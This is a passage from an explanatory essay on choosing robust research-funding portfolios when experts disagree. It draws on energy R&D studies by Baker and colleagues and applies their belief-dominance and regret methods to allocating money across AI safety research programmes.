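"Regret" here means the extra cost of not having chosen the best portfolio.

The same portfolio, with high funding for solar panels and carbon capture, is best under both Harvard's and FEEM's beliefs. But weighting the three teams equally leads to a portfolio close to the UMass choice, with low funding for solar panels, medium funding for carbon capture and a quarter of the total spending. The average doesn't follow the majority because, if the UMass experts are right, the portfolio that suits the other two teams costs almost $5 trillion too much, which outweighs what those teams would lose under the averaged choice. Similarly,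 the one expert who said 40% had more influence on the mean than the two who said 2% and 5%.

Baker and colleagues also found that all 13 surviving portfolios had high funding for electricity from biomass and that none had low funding for nuclear power. A government could act on both findings immediately, even if its advisers disagreed about the rest. Both would still hold if it later learned that one team was wrong and dropped that team's beliefs. More research on the technologies would be most useful where the surviving portfolios differ, and Baker and colleagues suggest studying solar panels and biofuels.

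### Disagreement about the danger as well

The 2020 analysis used a fixed temperature target, so it didn't need to estimate how much harm warming does. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff included that harm by combining the three elicitations with three models of climate damage (DICE, FUND and PAGE), which gave nine sets of beliefs.

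Of the 243 portfolios, 16 survived with a carbon tax of $125 per tonne, 37 with a tax of $50, and 56 with no climate policy. Weaker policies allow more warming, which makes the models' disagreement about its harm matter more, so fewer portfolios do badly under all nine sets of beliefs.

Kanyako and colleagues also identified the source of each disagreement. For nuclear power it was mostly the damage models, since DICE nearly always led to high funding and the other two to medium funding. For biofuels and carbon capture it was mainly the experts. A safety funder could similarly separate disagreements about whether a method will work from disagreements about how dangerous AI is. A technical pilot study would help only with the first kind.

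All 16 portfolios had high funding for solar panels and for electricity from biomass, but only two of the 13 portfolios that remained in the 2020 study had high funding for solar panels. Four of the 16 had low funding for nuclear power, while none of the 13 did. The two studies addressed different questions, so both could be right. But a portfolio called "robust" is robust only to the beliefs, models and policies that the analysts included.

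In a talk with the same title, Baker (2022) describes another drawback of keeping several beliefs: the funder's choices may be inconsistent over time. A funder who maximises expected benefit with a single distribution can make a plan today and expect to stand by it when the evidence comes in. With belief dominance, the later steps of a surviving plan will still be acceptable when their time comes, but other steps may become acceptable too. For example, a funder might reject every plan that closes the theory programme in 2029, then find in 2029 that closing it is acceptable. The advantage is that the funder can consider factors the model leaves out, such as whether a team would be hard to rebuild.

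### When diversification helps safety research

Spreading money across approaches works best when one success is enough and the failures are independent. If five approaches to detecting deceptive models each have a 20% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Now suppose that all five approaches need future models to reason in text that people can read, and that there is a 50% chance that they will. Each approach has a 40% chance of working if they do and none if they don't, so each still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls to 46%. Replacing one of the five with an equally promising approach that doesn't need readable text raises it to 55%. A safety portfolio of five teams in five organisations can look diverse and still depend on one assumption.

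Splitting the money can also leave every programme too small. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance of producing a usable method by 2029 if it gets $50 million, but only a 2% chance if it gets $10 million. Five such programmes with $10 million each have less than a 10% chance of producing at least one method by then, so the funder should fully fund one of them. Spreading the money is better only if $10 million gives each programme more than about a 7% chance. A short deadline makes the problem worse because the funder can't try the programmes one after another.

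The calculation changes again if safety requires several technologies to work together. Baker, Bosetti and Anadon's editorial *Energy Policy Special Issue on Defining Robust Energy R&D Portfolios* calls such technologies complements and gives solar power and storage as an example. A method for detecting dangerous models and a way to stop thieves from copying those models could also be complements. If the funder needs both, and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of getting both is only 25% when their results are independent. That chance would be higher if the two tended to succeed or fail together.

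Whether to diversify also depends on the funder's size. A donor who gives $100,000 to a field that receives more than a billion dollars a year hardly changes any marginal return or how diversified the field is, so they can give it all to whichever programme looks best at present spending. Coefficient Giving can't reason this way because its grants are large enough to change marginal returns.

A large funder could also divide the money among the experts and let each spend a share, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does for most of its budget. In the example with three programmes, experts 1 and 2 would each put their $10 million into monitoring and expert 3 would choose theory. The average benefit would be 7.5 units, slightly less than the 7.6 from the even split. But if four more experts joined the panel and repeated expert 1's opinion, theory's share would fall from a third to a seventh.

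### When too many portfolios survive

Critics of belief dominance object that it often fails to narrow the options to one. A committee may be able to manage a list of 16 energy portfolios, but probably not 56. AI safety experts' estimates of the danger differ so widely that a list based on them could be even longer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if beliefs differ enough, the surviving portfolios may have nothing in common, in which case the method provides little useful information.

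Adding experts makes this worse. Suppose a fourth expert joins the panel, puts k at 3 for human feedback, and thinks monitoring and theory are worthless. All five portfolios would survive, including the two that the other three experts agreed to reject. The even split between monitoring and theory would still have the highest average. One eccentric opinion has limited influence on an average of many, but it can stop belief dominance from discarding anything. An organiser who uses belief dominance therefore has to be more careful about whose beliefs to include than one who averages.

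Supporters reply that the list of survivors is meant to be a starting point for negotiation. Baker and colleagues ranked the 13 energy portfolios under 5,150 possible sets of weights for the three teams. The portfolio favoured by equal weights came first or second half the time, but sometimes fell as low as tenth. Two others were in the top four half the time and rarely fell below sixth, so a cautious committee might prefer one of them. This ranking is helpful, but counting every set of weights equally is also a judgement about the experts, because it gives each team a third of the weight on average.

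The funder could instead compare the surviving portfolios by worst-case regret, the most that each could fall short of the best portfolio. In the example with the original three experts, the even split is never more than 2.4 units below the best of the five portfolios, while all theory can be 6.9 units below it and all monitoring 9.7. Choosing by average benefit leads to the same portfolio here, as it often will when returns diminish smoothly, but in the energy study the two criteria led to different portfolios.

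Reducing the disagreement may be more valuable than finding a better rule for making decisions despite it. In *Decision Frameworks and the Investment in R&D*, Baker, Olaleye and Aleluia Reis (2015) applied several decision rules, including two that penalise disagreement, to the three energy elicitations. They suggest that the results may be most useful for deciding which elicitation data to improve.

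In the example, a funder who learned which expert was right before choosing among the five portfolios would expect 9.2 units instead of 7.6. The whole gain comes from learning whether expert 3 is right about theory, since experts 1 and 2 would both put all the money into monitoring.
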